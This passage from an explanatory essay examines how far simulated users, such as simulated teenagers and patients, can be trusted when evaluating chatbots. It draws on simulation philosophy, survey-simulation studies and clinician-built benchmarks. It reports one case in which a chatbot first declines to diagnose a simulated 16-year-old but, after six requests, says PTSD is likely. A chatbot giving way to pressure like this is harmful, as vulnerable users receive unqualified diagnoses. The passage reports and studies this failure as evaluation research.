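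The training has a related weakness, since the same Observer draws the graph and later reconstructs it from the simulated patient's behaviour. If the graph wrongly shows shame making patients talkative, the Observer can find that arrow again in a talkative simulated patient and count this as a success. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the reconstruction mainly measures consistency between the behaviour and the graph, and doesn't establish that the graph captures what drives real people.

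Cognitive scientists and economists have more exact theories of how people change their minds. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026) put four of these theories into language models that played the role of a court receiving evidence from a prosecutor.

Imagine a juror who thinks there is a 20% chance that the defendant is guilty, and then hears testimony that is four times as likely if he is guilty as if he is innocent. Under Bayes' rule, her odds of guilt go from 1:4 to 1:1, so she now believes there is a 50% chance. A second rule, affine distortion, mixes the Bayesian answer with some reference belief:

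new belief = χ · (reference belief) + (1 − χ) · (Bayesian belief)

If the reference is her starting belief and χ is 0.5, she only gets to 35%. In motivated updating, χ isn't fixed. She chooses it by trading off accuracy against her wish to stay near what she already believed. The last rule, from the economist David Grether, raises each part of Bayes' rule to a power:

new odds = (old odds)^α · (strength of the evidence)^β

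With α = 1 and β = 2 she overreacts to the testimony, and ends up at 80%.

Cheng and colleagues found that large models followed these rules fairly well when the prompt described them, although even a model told to follow Bayes' rule gave different verdicts depending on the order of the evidence. Small models often failed to follow the rules at all. The team then trained three small models, rewarding them for beliefs close to the one the relevant equation gave. On rules with parameter values outside the training range, the average error fell by 26.5%. Further training can therefore move a model towards a chosen account of human thinking, as well as away from human text. But the error is the distance from the equation's answer, so the result doesn't show whether anyone actually reasons that way.

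The team did make one comparison with people, using 56,623 cases from 446 sessions of the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. For each session, they put the values of α and β that best fitted the verdicts in the prompt. The stronger models matched the real verdicts more often with these prompts than with an ordinary persona, by roughly 4.7% to 9.1%. That is encouraging, but the fitted values gave the models information about the court that a persona lacks. The study also treats the values as belonging to a judge, although juries decided guilt at the Old Bailey, so one pair of numbers represents many people.

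To use such a rule for a simulated patient, an evaluator would need to know which rule patients follow, what its parameter values are, and how strong a chatbot's remark is as evidence. In the court cases, Gemini 2.5 Pro estimated the strength of each piece of evidence, and crowdworkers' judgements largely agreed with its estimates. Nobody has similar figures for a chatbot telling a worried person that her headache is probably nothing. The equations also produce only a degree of belief, which the evaluator would still have to turn into a message.

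### Simulating people without established equations

Social scientists faced the same lack of theory long before language models. In agent-based modelling, they program many simple individuals, let them interact, and see what patterns result. In the 1980s, programmers found that simulated starlings form a convincing flock when each bird responds only to its neighbours.

In simulations of people, it was harder to say where the rules should come from. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, write that modellers often assumed whatever rules made sense to them, with no clear link to data or existing theory. Several sets of rules can produce the same pattern, so a simulation that reproduced a pattern gave a sufficient explanation without showing that it was the true one. Critics of Schelling's segregation model, for example, point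 out that racism and discriminatory lending can also segregate a city.

When applied to simulated users, this tradition can show only that a given set of assumptions could produce a given result. It has no tested laws of behaviour that an evaluator could use to estimate how often that result occurs.

Many researchers have now replaced the simple rules with language models, which can at least remember, argue and hold a conversation. Larooij and Törnberg reviewed 35 of these studies and concluded that few had dealt properly with validation. Zhao and colleagues found that 22 of the 35 relied mainly on whether people or language models judged the behaviour believable. Comparing the behaviour with data can reveal errors that these judgements would miss. For example, people tend to copy the first like or dislike on a comment, and the simulated Reddit users in one of the studies did so more than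 people do, which someone reading a few of their comments could easily have missed.

### A pattern and its cause

Zhao and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Carl Craver. You can multiply with two sticks marked with logarithmic scales and get the same answers as a person who multiplies correctly, but the sticks don't reproduce the process most people use to get those answers.

They turn this into a scale with four levels. A level 0 simulation is a sandbox with no defined target. At level 1, the simulation reproduces some clearly defined pattern, by whatever means. At level 2, its makers also say which parts of the simulation stand for which real causes, so that others can test those claims and could prove them wrong. Level 3 adds evidence for the claims, though the evidence is never complete. A higher level isn't always better, since a level 1 simulation may be enough for brainstorming.

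The scale is for simulations of social phenomena, but it fits simulated users quite well. A language model with a persona is usually at level 1. SimAI reaches level 2 because its makers say what each part of the graph represents, and the published cases are some evidence for the graphs. There is much less evidence that the arrows match the causes of behaviour in real patients.

The difference matters most when the chatbot changes. Suppose many depressed patients write short replies because they are ashamed, while a simulated patient does so because its persona includes the word "brief". The transcripts could look identical. If a company then makes its chatbot warmer, the real patients may feel less ashamed and write more, while the simulated one keeps its replies short. An evaluator relying on the simulation would wrongly conclude that warmth makes no difference. Evaluators constantly face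 this problem, because a new chatbot sends replies that nobody has received before.

Something can predict an event without causing it, as a barometer predicts storms. Zhao and colleagues accept this kind of prediction wherever modellers can check it against what actually happened. They object to using a simulation that people merely find believable to predict the effects of something new.

Philosophers are having a similar argument about whether language models can replace the human participants in psychology experiments. Flórez Sánchez thinks the argument rests on two older problems. The first is what makes a model represent its target. Some philosophers think the model has to share relevant properties with the target, as a scale model of a bridge does. Others think representation depends on how scientists build the model and what they can infer from it. The second is opacity. Humphreys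 calls a process opaque when people don't know the elements of it that matter for justifying the result, and language models are plainly opaque in this sense.

Some argue that a process with a good enough record deserves trust even if nobody can see how it works. Critics reply that a bad process can give right answers for a while, so they want to examine how it works. Flórez Sánchez sorts researchers into "trustful" and "distrustful" camps and thinks each can learn from the other. He would like researchers who test simulated people to study the model's internal workings at the same time. He considers language models useful for exploration in psychology, but thinks it careless to assume that success with one mental trait carries over to another.

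A simulated storm is less opaque than a language model. Nobody can follow all the arithmetic, but meteorologists know which equations the computer is approximating and why they chose them. The developers of a language model don't know what it has learned about patients, so they can't point to a trusted equation behind its messages. Simulated users can still be useful, but for now most of the case for them has to come from their track record and from people who know patients.

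### What clinicians contribute

Evaluators of mental-health chatbots mostly get their knowledge of patients from clinicians. In *SAFE-Teen*, Mock, Chen and colleagues (2026) relied on clinicians about as heavily as anyone has. They tested 18 chatbot configurations with simulated teenagers aged 13 to 17, and twelve American clinicians helped design the test. Seven answered a public advertisement that drew more than 100 applications, and the team hired them only after a paid trial. The other five were already collaborators. The clinicians had between 2 and 26 years of experience, with a median of nine, in settings that included schools, hospitals and private practice.

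The clinicians wrote 106 scenarios. For each one, they filled in a form about the teenager, including the people in the teenager's life, the help available and the teenager's reason for turning to a chatbot. They wrote the opening message and listed facts the teenager might reveal later. They also had to say whether the scenario came from one real case, several cases, a common pattern in their practice, or their imagination. At least one other clinician then checked whether the age, wording and level of risk seemed realistic.

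The team expanded the scenarios into 983 versions by varying how the teenager responds. When a chatbot refuses a request, for example, the teenager accepts the refusal in one version, rephrases the request in another, and keeps pressing in a third. Everything up to that point stays the same. A language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, wrote the teenager's messages, following the clinicians' outline but adapting to the chatbot's last message.

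This is a good use of expert knowledge. A programmer would probably not think of a teenager who won't tell her therapist about her nightmares because she dreads another family meeting. But Mock and colleagues acknowledge that the scenarios reflect what these particular clinicians have seen in practice, and clinicians see only the teenagers who reach them. Some teenagers confide in a chatbot because they don't want to talk to a clinician, and even a very experienced therapist may know little about how these teenagers write to a chatbot late at night.

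The form's question about where a scenario came from is useful because Winsberg requires modelling principles to be reliable. A scenario from a real case at least records something that happened, while an invented one depends entirely on the clinician's judgement. It would be interesting to know whether chatbots fail at different rates on the two.

### What a realism rating supports

Clinicians also judge whether the simulated person is realistic. The SAFE-Teen team tried seven language models as the teenager and narrowed them down to two. They took five pairings of a scenario with a chatbot and had both finalists play the teenager in each, which gave ten conversations. Four clinicians, who didn't know which model had written what, gave 24 ratings in all:

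| Model playing the teenager | Very realistic | Mostly realistic | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 4 | 7 | 1 |

The team had to choose one model, and Terra was a sensible choice because it did slightly better. But the difference is small. If the two models were equally realistic and the ratings were independent, a gap at least this large in the number of "very realistic" ratings would occur about 41% of the time. The ratings weren't fully independent, because two or three clinicians rated each conversation.

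Ten clinicians later rated the simulated teenager's realism in another 30 conversations while checking the automatic judge. That brings the total to 40 conversations, compared with 32,555 in the main evaluation. No teenagers checked the messages. In the comparison of simulators, the clinicians also knew that every conversation was simulated. A harder test would have mixed in real conversations and asked the clinicians to tell them apart.

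Li and colleagues tested SimAI more thoroughly. Each of 30 mental-health professionals and trainees wrote a profile of a patient with a condition they said they knew well, then interviewed four different simulators of that patient for 15 minutes each, without knowing which was which. Interviewing is a better test than reading a transcript, because an interviewer can follow up on anything that seems odd. SimAI had the highest average rating for authenticity, 4.60 out of 5, but scored 3.87 for staying in role, while the best of the others scored 4.47. Li and colleagues say the ratings don't show that the simulator's internal psychology matches that of real patients.

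Excellent ratings, even from hundreds of clinicians, would not show whether a simulator gives each kind of answer as often as real patients do. Suppose that when a chatbot asks people with suicidal thoughts whether they have any, 60 out of 100 deny it, 30 give a vague answer and 10 say yes. If a simulated patient always says yes, every clinician could correctly rate each of its answers "very realistic", because some real patients do say exactly that. But an evaluator who used this simulator would never see how the chatbot handles the 90 who deny it or answer vaguely.

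A realism rating therefore supports the claim that a message *could* have come from a patient. That may be enough to show that a chatbot can fail. In one SAFE-Teen conversation, a simulated 16-year-old with nightmares about an abusive aunt asks Claude Sonnet 5.5 whether this is post-traumatic stress disorder. The chatbot first says it can't diagnose anyone, but the teenager keeps asking, and on the sixth request the chatbot says the disorder is likely. If a clinician agrees that a teenager might write these messages, the developers have found a real problem.

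The experiment can't show how often real teenagers ask six times, because the team decided how many of the simulated teenagers would press. Without extra safety instructions, the chatbots' failure rate on diagnosing mental-health conditions was 11.8 percentage points higher when the simulated teenager pressed than when the teenager accepted the refusal. If one teenager in ten presses, pressing adds about 1.2 points to the overall rate, and if half of them do, it adds nearly 6.

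The overall failure rate was 43.3%, and 24.9% when the chatbot had instructions that told it the user was a teenager and how to keep them safe. These rates are a poor guide to how often a teenager gets a bad answer, because Mock and colleagues count a chatbot as failing a criterion in a scenario if it fails in *any* of about nine versions of that scenario. A chatbot with an independent 10% chance of failing in each version would fail at least once in nine versions 61% of the time. Counting failures this way is still reasonable when looking for weaknesses.

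More variety alone doesn't solve the problem. SimAI scored 0.97 for the variety of behaviour across repeated simulations of the same short profile, on a scale where 1 means that the runs have nothing in common. Li and colleagues treat this as a strength, and it is certainly better than giving the same answer every time. However, they didn't measure how much real patients with the same profile differ from one another. If real patients would score 0.8, SimAI's patients are too varied.

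Clinicians may well know something about how common these behaviours are. A psychiatrist who has asked a thousand teenagers about suicidal thoughts will have a fair idea of how many deny them at first. Evaluators could ask for these estimates, but they mostly ask about realism instead, which is a little strange. Still, her estimate would be about teenagers answering a psychiatrist in a clinic, and they might answer a chatbot quite differently. The only way to find out would be to look at what teenagers write to chatbots.

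A clinician's rating also can't show what patients do next. If a simulated patient agrees to ring a helpline, a clinician can confirm that real patients sometimes agree too, but she can't tell from the transcript how many of the real patients who write those words go on to ring it.

Low ratings are in some ways more useful than high ones. If several clinicians say that no patient would write a certain message, the simulator probably has a fault, and the developers know where to look. SIM-VAIL also asked clinicians about realism, which is worth doing for this reason alone. A simulator that passes has avoided the mistakes clinicians can spot by reading, but it may still send the wrong messages too often, which they can't spot that way.

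## Simulation techniques and their record of success

Winsberg's third kind of background knowledge is proven computational techniques. For example, a technique for simulating patients would deserve some trust if it had repeatedly predicted how often real patients deny suicidal thoughts, even if nobody could explain how it worked. Artificial viscosity, one of Winsberg's examples, shows how physicists come to trust such a technique.

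### Artificial viscosity

A shock wave is a thin layer of gas in which the pressure, density and speed change abruptly. In ordinary air it can be less than a thousandth of a millimetre thick, while one cell of a simulation's grid may be a centimetre wide or much more. The computer calculates each cell from the differences between neighbouring cells, which is accurate enough when conditions change gradually. But at a shock, conditions jump from one cell to the next, so the calculated pressure overshoots. The error carries into the next step, and false ripples spread out behind the shock.

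In a real shock, friction within the gas (its viscosity) turns some of the energy of motion into heat. This happens in a layer too thin for the grid to resolve, so in the simulation that energy stays in the motion and causes the ripples.

John von Neumann and Robert Richtmyer published a remedy in 1950. Wherever the gas is contracting, they added a false pressure q to the real one:

q = c²ρ(Δu)²

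Here ρ is the density of the gas, Δu is the change in its speed across the cell, and c is a number the modeller chooses. Because the formula squares Δu, q is tiny in ordinary flow and large at a shock. If the speed changes by 1 metre per second across an ordinary cell and by 300 across a cell at the shock, q is 90,000 times larger at the shock for gas of the same density. The extra pressure resists the contraction and turns energy of motion into heat, as real viscosity would.

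The simulated shock is now several cells wide, which is thousands of times too thick, so the simulation gets the inside of the shock wrong. But it still gets the shock's speed and the state of the gas on either side right, because these are determined by the conservation of mass, momentum and energy, which the altered equations preserve.

Winsberg concludes that a technique can be reliable without being true. Physicists don't believe that any gas has this viscosity, but they trust the technique because it has led to accurate predictions. *When Simulations Conflict* (Fields, 2014), a philosophy thesis about Winsberg's account, explains that these successes also give physicists some confidence when they apply the technique to a system nobody has simulated before.

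A simulated user therefore doesn't need to think like a person. If a persona prompt reliably produced the right proportion of patients who deny suicidal thoughts, it wouldn't matter that nothing in the model resembled shame. But evaluators would need to show that the technique has a good record, and that this record applies to the chatbot and patients they want to study.

### What a good record requires

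Simulations that use artificial viscosity make specific predictions, such as the speed of a shock, that experiments can test. Physicists have used the technique for more than seventy years on many different flows, often ones it had not been tried on before, so its success is unlikely to be luck or the result of choosing c to fit one case. They have also learned where it fails. For example, it can make the simulated gas too hot where a shock bounces off a wall.

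Physicists can also explain why the false term does so little harm: the conservation laws determine the results they care about. Evaluators have no such explanation for the faults of simulated users. A simulated patient who is too polite might be harmless in a test of one chatbot but misleading in a test of another that responds differently to rudeness. Evaluators therefore have to rely more than physicists do on the technique's record of success.

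A comparable record for simulated users would contain predictions about what people write, made before anyone looked at the human data. It would cover many chatbots and many kinds of user, including some not used to develop the technique. The predictions would also have to specify which aspects of users' behaviour they cover, because a simulator could do well on some and badly on others. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) divides realism into eight dimensions, including what users are trying to do, the feedback they give, the length of their messages and the errors in them.

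### Persona prompts and behavioural instructions

Language models given only a persona tend to carry their assistant habits into the user's role. *SimulatorArena* (2025), which tests simulated users on maths problems and document writing, reports that GPT-4o wrote wordy, overly polite messages when it played the user.

In *RealUserSim*, Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026) measured how far this default is from real users. They took 600 conversations from WildChat, a large public collection of chats between people and language models, and had GPT-4o play the user in a new version of each, told only what the real user had wanted. A separate run of GPT-4o, not told which version was real, judged that the simulated user matched the real one's writing style only 6.2% of the time.

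An evaluator might try to fix this by adding an instruction such as "You are extremely distraught". In customer-service scenarios from τ-bench, this instruction led Llama 3-70b to write stage directions in which the customer sobbed and choked back tears, while GPT-4o wrote only that it was really upset. When the scenarios included behavioural instructions, GPT-5-mini's messages grew from an average of 514 characters to 1,218. Zhu and colleagues call this exaggeration "directive amplification".

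The same instruction can produce a very different customer depending on which model plays the user. The exaggeration also affects the results for the system under test. Across six user-playing models, removing the behavioural instructions raised the customer-service system's average success rate on retail tasks from 61.4% to 68.4%, but made almost no difference on airline tasks.

Mental-health evaluations rely heavily on instructions of this kind. SAFE-Teen, for example, tells a simulated teenager to keep pressing after a refusal. If the model simulating the user exaggerates this behavior, the chatbot may look worse than it is. The six models are fairly old and newer ones may exaggerate less, but evaluators would need to compare the newer models with people to find out.

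### Profiles from real chats

Zhu and colleagues propose basing instructions on real behaviour instead of inventing them. They had GPT-4o read each WildChat user's past conversations and write up to 15 commands, such as using "hmm" when hesitating, with examples from the user's messages. This produced 7,275 profiles. Before each test, they removed any examples that might have come from the conversation the model would replay.

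The profiles made the simulated users noticeably more like the real ones:

| What the judge compared | Match rate without profile | Match rate with profile |
|---|---|---|
| Mood and personality | 7.2% | 39.0% |
| Writing style | 6.2% | 26.2% |
| Technical knowledge | 93.3% | 93.2% |
| How the user shares information | 7.7% | 36.0% |
| Pacing | 6.5% | 32.0% |
| Average | 24.2% | 45.3% |

Technical knowledge raises both averages. Excluding it, the average would be 6.9% without a profile and 33.3% with one, so the profiles help a great deal, but the simulated user still fails to match about two thirds of the time. In medical conversations, the average with a profile was 39.4%.

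These figures are hard to assess because people don't write the same way every day. If two real conversations by the same person matched only half the time, 45.3% would be excellent. Using GPT-4o as the judge is another problem, because it also played the user and the chatbot, and it may overlook faults in its own writing that a person would notice.

Zhu and colleagues also used the profiles in τ-bench, where the customer-service system's average success rate fell by 3.2 percentage points on airline tasks and 3.5 on retail tasks. They see this as evidence that the profiles provide a realistic stress test, but a harder test isn't necessarily more realistic. The effect was also inconsistent, since assigning different profiles to the tasks changed the airline result for a single user-playing model by 8 points on average, and some models' results improved when they had profiles.

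Other researchers have begun to use the technique, and *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) includes it as a baseline for a newer method. Reuse alone isn't a record of success, but the technique would start to have one if later studies found similar improvements with other models and with human judges.

### Simulations built from interviews

Interviewing the people one wants to simulate provides richer information. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) interviewed 1,052 American adults for *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. They first built the simulations with GPT-4o and have since rebuilt them with Claude Opus 5.5.

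An AI interviewer spoke with each participant for about two hours, covering their life story, family, work and opinions. Participants then answered the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes and circumstances. They also took a personality test, played economic games for real money and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview, which let the team measure how consistent each person's responses were over time.

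The model received different kinds of information about each person and predicted survey answers that the team had withheld:

| Basis for the prediction | Correct survey answers |
|---|---|
| The most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% |
| Short self-description | 59.7% |
| Demographics | 60.4% |
| Answers to other survey questions | 69.3% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
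| The same person's answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

The short self-descriptions, the closest thing here to an ordinary persona, worked about as well as assigning everyone the most common answer. Interviews did much better, and most of the benefit remained when the team randomly removed 80% of each transcript, so a fairly short interview might be enough.

The simulations predicted participants' opinions fairly well, but not their choices in economic games, such as how much money to give to someone else. None of this extra information helped with the games. On a scale from 0 to 1, the simulations' choices differed from the participants' by 0.27 to 0.29 on average, about the same as the error of 0.28 from predicting the average choice for everyone. When participants played again two weeks later, their choices differed from their first ones by 0.21.

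The simulations also exaggerated the effects of the experiments. The typical simulated effect was 8.2 times as large as the effect on people with demographics alone, and 4.9 times as large with interviews and survey answers. The simulated effects correlated with the real ones at 0.92, but across only five experiments. If simulated users similarly exaggerate the effect of a change to a chatbot, a small improvement in safety could look like a large one.

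### The record on surveys

Surveys provide the longest record for simulated people, because researchers can check predictions against millions of existing answers. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, used the General Social Survey and the World Values Survey, which covered 63 countries. They gave four models the demographics of a real respondent and asked how that person would answer. They compared the models' predictions with a lookup table of the most common answers among other respondents with similar demographics.

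The table was right 58.9% of the time on the American survey, and no model beat it. On the World Values Survey, where many questions use a ten-point scale, the table scored 38.8% and the models scored between 17.0% and 24.9% when they gave a single answer. The models' answers were also further from the correct ones on average, so strict scoring doesn't explain the gap.

This comparison somewhat favors the table, which contains real answers to the same questions it is used to predict. A researcher who had those answers might not need a simulation. But the comparison still shows that the demographic prompts added no useful information about individuals.

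The simulated people were also far more typical of their groups than real people are. Political views explain about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but they explained up to about 67% of it among simulated Americans. Someone who relied on the simulation would wrongly conclude that trust in banks is highly polarised. All four models exaggerated differences between groups, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so more than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

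The results for whole populations were much better. Chen and colleagues measured the distance between simulated and real distributions of answers on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different). On the American survey, the distance was 0.011 to 0.023 when the models stated a probability for each answer and 0.056 to 0.090 when they gave one answer per person.

Evaluators can't easily copy the more accurate method, because a chatbot needs a message to reply to. They could ask a model what proportion of patients would deny having suicidal thoughts, then use that proportion to decide whether each simulated patient denies them. But they would have to check the proportion against real patients.

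### From surveys to conversations

Unlike a survey respondent, who picks from a list of options and goes to the next question, a person talking to a chatbot has to decide what to mention, how to say it and when to give up. Each decision depends on what the chatbot has just written, so an early mistake by a simulated user can therefore affect the rest of the conversation.

Some of these mistakes have no equivalent in a survey. In an example from *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026), a real user complained to a coding assistant that a display was "just like not updating". A simulated user on the same project identified a programming error and told the assistant how to fix it. In that test, simulated users' messages contained code 3.46 times as often as real users' messages did. A coding assistant would probably look better than it is if simulated users did some of its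 work.

A simulator's performance can also depend on the system it is talking to. *Reliable User Simulation in Complex Multi-Step Workflows* (2026) paired one simulated user with several styles of assistant. The simulated user completed 62.8% of its workflows correctly with an assistant that reported only success or failure, and 92.8% with one that restated each attempt. The simulated user had trouble keeping track of its own attempts, and the second assistant's replies gave it a record of them.

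Giving the simulated user its own record of past attempts nearly removed the difference. But an evaluator who had tested the simulator only with the more helpful assistant would not have known that the simulator had this fault, and might have blamed the other assistant for failures that the simulated user caused.

Success on surveys is therefore weak evidence that a simulated user will write realistic messages. It does suggest that language models have learned a good deal about what people think. This knowledge could help when a chatbot's failure depends mainly on the user's opinions, but many failures depend on what users say and what they leave out.

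### Replacing the model

Artificial viscosity is a formula, so physicists can move it to a new computer without changing the technique. Simulating a user takes both a persona prompt and a language model, so the technique changes whenever developers replace the model, which they do every few months.

The study by Park and colleagues is a useful test of this because they ran all of it with both GPT-4o and Claude Opus 5.5. The Opus 5.5 simulations predicted 3.5 to 4.5 percentage points more of the survey answers correctly, and the kinds of information given to the simulations ranked in the same order by accuracy with both models. But some errors were larger with Opus 5.5. Its answers from demographic prompts varied 70% as much as real people's answers, compared with 94% for GPT-4o. Its interview-based simulations exaggerated experimental effects by a factor of 5.2, compared with 3.3 for GPT-4o.

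The team also simplified the prompts between the two versions, so the change of model may not have caused all of these changes. Either way, a researcher who had checked the spread of answers with GPT-4o could not have assumed it would stay the same. The broader finding that interviews work better than demographics held in both versions, and an evaluator could reasonably expect it to hold for the next model too.

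Even models in use at the same time can differ in how well they simulate users. Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, studied WildChat conversations in which the chatbot either challenged or endorsed something the user had said. Among real users who replied, 20.5% pushed back after a challenge and 8.2% after an endorsement. One GPT-based simulator pushed back 27.1% of the time in both cases. Another GPT-based simulator and two Claude-based ones distinguished between the cases about as well as real users did. Huang concludes that researchers should measure this distinction for each simulator.

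Evaluators would need to keep a set of human conversations and repeat the comparison whenever they change the model. This is inconvenient, but it takes much less work than collecting new conversations each time.

### Pilot studies and group-level patterns

Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* that the problems in this record are tractable and that most studies have tried only a few of the available ways to improve accuracy. Researchers can use interviews, train models on social-science data, or ask a model to predict behaviour as an expert would instead of playing a role.

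The best evidence Anthis and colleagues offer comes from a project that used language models to predict the results of 70 American survey experiments. According to *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026), GPT-4's predictions correlated with the real effects at 0.91 after an adjustment for measurement error. Anthis and colleagues describe this as 91% of the variation, but a correlation of 0.91 corresponds to about 83%. The correlations for two versions of the older GPT-3 were only −0.09 and 0.25, so the technique has become much more accurate as models have improved.

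However, ordinary people who made the same predictions scored 0.84, so many of the results were fairly easy to guess. Anthis and colleagues point out that the project didn't report separately on the results that people found hard to predict. Those results matter more for a new chatbot, because its effects on users may also be hard to predict.

Anthis and colleagues recommend simulations for pilot studies and exploratory research, where overlooking an interesting possibility can be worse than a false alarm. They want progress on what they call "alienness" and "generalization" before researchers rely on simulations more widely. A simulation is alien if it matches human behaviour by non-human means, and it generalises if it stays accurate in situations unlike those already studied.

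On Winsberg's account, alienness isn't a fault in itself, since artificial viscosity is unlike anything in a real gas. But alienness makes generalisation harder to predict, because nobody knows what the match between simulated and human behaviour depends on. Anthis and colleagues encourage researchers to publish their simulated predictions before collecting human data, but had not yet seen anyone do this. A few years of such predictions, including the failures, would give simulated users a record much closer to artificial viscosity's.

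A more cautious approach would be to use simulated people only to estimate group-level patterns. The survey results partly support this, since the models reproduced the overall distribution of answers far better than they predicted individuals. An evaluator who wants a failure rate doesn't need to predict what any particular patient will write.

A failure may depend on a combination of user traits. Suppose 20% of a chatbot's users are in danger and 20% write vaguely, and the chatbot fails only when someone in danger writes vaguely. If the traits are independent, it fails with 4% of users. If a simulator has the right proportion of each trait but makes every user who is in danger write vaguely, the chatbot fails with 20% of simulated users.

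Simulated people tend to exaggerate the connections between survey answers. In the study by Park and colleagues, the average strength of the correlation between two answers was 0.12 for real people, 0.36 for simulations given demographics, and 0.21 for simulations given interviews and survey answers. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026) notes that researchers have usually scored simulated respondents one question at a time, which can't reveal this problem. Group-level results are riskier when they depend on how several behaviours go together than when they concern a single behaviour that someone has checked.

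### Trust in the parts and trust in the whole

Winsberg thinks a technique's record of success counts in favor of each new simulation that uses it. The philosophers John Symons and Ramón Alvarado object that trust in methods doesn't automatically extend to an instrument built with them. A telescope made from excellent glass, with a proven method of grinding lenses, can still produce blurred images. Astronomers would test it on objects they already know before believing what it shows of anything new.

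Winsberg can accept part of this objection, since he also cares how skilfully people use their background knowledge. But it is serious for simulated users, which combine parts that researchers have mostly tested separately. An evaluator might use a model that does well on surveys, personas that clinicians have approved and writing styles from real chats, and the simulated patient could still be wrong even if each part is good.

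Zhu and colleagues found signs of this when they gave simulated customers real writing styles. In one airline task, the customer had to cancel two reservations and leave other passengers' bookings alone. The simulated customer gave both reservation codes when it had no style profile, but with a terse profile it asked the system to cancel "the reservations as listed", and the system cancelled four. A real customer who writes tersely would still know which two she wanted to cancel, and might well have named them.

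The profiles also made the simulated users' technical knowledge less realistic. In conversations about technology, the simulated user's knowledge matched the real user's 99% of the time without a profile and 89% with one, because instructions to use technical language made some simulated users sound too expert. Evaluators should therefore test the finished simulated user, even when they have good reasons to trust everything that went into it.

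### When good simulations disagree

Fields raises another problem for Winsberg. He describes two climate simulations that are both well supported by theory, expert judgement and proven techniques. Researchers used them to predict which parts of North America would suit an insect called the pea leafminer, and in some cases the predictions conflicted drastically. Winsberg's principles supported both simulations, so researchers couldn't use them to decide which one to believe.

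Experimenters who get conflicting results can repeat the experiments and see which result holds up, but repeating a simulation mostly shows that the program works as its makers intended. Fields therefore suggests adding a requirement from Wendy Parker's work on climate models that several simulations using different methods should give similar results. He adds that the models should be well built and diverse. If they still disagree, scientists should admit that they don't have enough reason to believe either result.

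Winsberg could reply that background knowledge comes in degrees, and that a conflict between simulations shows that it is weaker on that question than people thought. This seems right, but someone has to notice the conflict first, so it is still good advice to run more than one simulation.

Different simulated users also give conflicting results. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, in *Lost in Simulation*, found that success rates on retail tasks varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which language model played the user. One response is to run several models and trust the results on which they agree, but this helps less if the models make the same mistakes.

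Suppose k simulators each estimate a chatbot's failure rate, their errors have the same variance σ², and the errors of any two have a correlation of r. The variance of the sum of the errors has k terms of σ² and k(k − 1) terms of rσ². Dividing by k² gives the variance of the average:

σ² · (1 + (k − 1)r) / k

If the errors of five simulators are independent, their correlation r is 0, and averaging the simulators reduces the error variance to a fifth of a single simulator's. If r is 0.8, averaging reduces it only to (1 + 4 × 0.8) / 5, or 84%. Five such simulators are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones (1 / 0.84 ≈ 1.19), and even an unlimited number would be equivalent to only 1.25.

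If a single simulator's estimate is typically off by 10 percentage points, the average of five simulators with independent errors would be off by about 4.5. If their errors had a correlation of 0.8, the average would be off by about 9.2. In that case, the five estimates could also lie close together, which would make the average look much more trustworthy than it is.

The formula is optimistic in one respect, because it assumes the errors average out to zero over many studies. If all the simulators are too polite, their average will be too polite no matter how many there are.

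The 0.8 figure is only an illustration, and the true correlation probably varies between behaviours. But language models are likely to share errors, because developers train them on much of the same text and in similar ways. All four models that Chen and colleagues tested exaggerated the differences between groups, although they came from two companies.

*Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) compares simulators based on GPT, Claude, Gemini and Qwen models. The simulators scored between about 0.63 and 0.68 on a measure of distance from real users' behaviour in coding conversations, while real users themselves scored 0.32. Any of these simulators would therefore give roughly the same amount of error. This doesn't prove that they make the same mistakes, because simulators can be equally far from real users in different directions.

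In Huang's results, by contrast, three simulators responded to challenges as people do and one did not, so comparing models would have exposed the fault. Disagreement between simulators is more informative than agreement, because at least one of them must be wrong if they disagree, whereas they could agree because they share a mistake.

Evaluators can get a more independent check from methods that are unlikely to fail in the same way as a language model. They could ask clinicians to estimate how often patients behave in a given way, or hire actors to play some of the patients. A few hundred conversations with real users would be better still, and could also help correct the simulated results statistically. Even a small human sample has errors that are largely unrelated to those of language models, so it may add more evidence than another five models would.

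## Direct comparisons of simulated users with people

Suppose a customer-service system solves 95% of problems however the customer writes. Almost any simulated customer would reproduce that rate, including one that writes nothing like a person, so matching the rate for real customers would be weak evidence that the simulation is realistic.

Wendy Parker has applied this thought to computer simulations, using the philosopher of science Deborah Mayo's idea of a severe test. A claim passes a severe test if the results agree with it and probably wouldn't have if the claim were false. Mayo doesn't define severity by how probable the claim is, but a rough calculation with probabilities shows why severity matters. Suppose there is an even chance that a simulator is realistic, and a realistic one would match the human data 95% of the time. If an unrealistic one would match 90% of the time, a match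 raises the chance that the simulator is realistic from 50% to only 51%. If an unrealistic one would match 10% of the time, a match raises the chance to 90%.

The same comparison can be a severe test of one claim and a weak test of another. For example, comparing word counts would show that a simulated patient writes too much, but not that it follows advice too readily.

### Simulated patients and medical advice

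Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested whether chatbots help people decide what to do about a medical problem. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache, and agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. The team asked 1,298 adults in the UK to imagine being the patient. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home.

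When the chatbots received the full scenario directly, they named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time on average. People using the same chatbots did so much less often, and less often than the control group.

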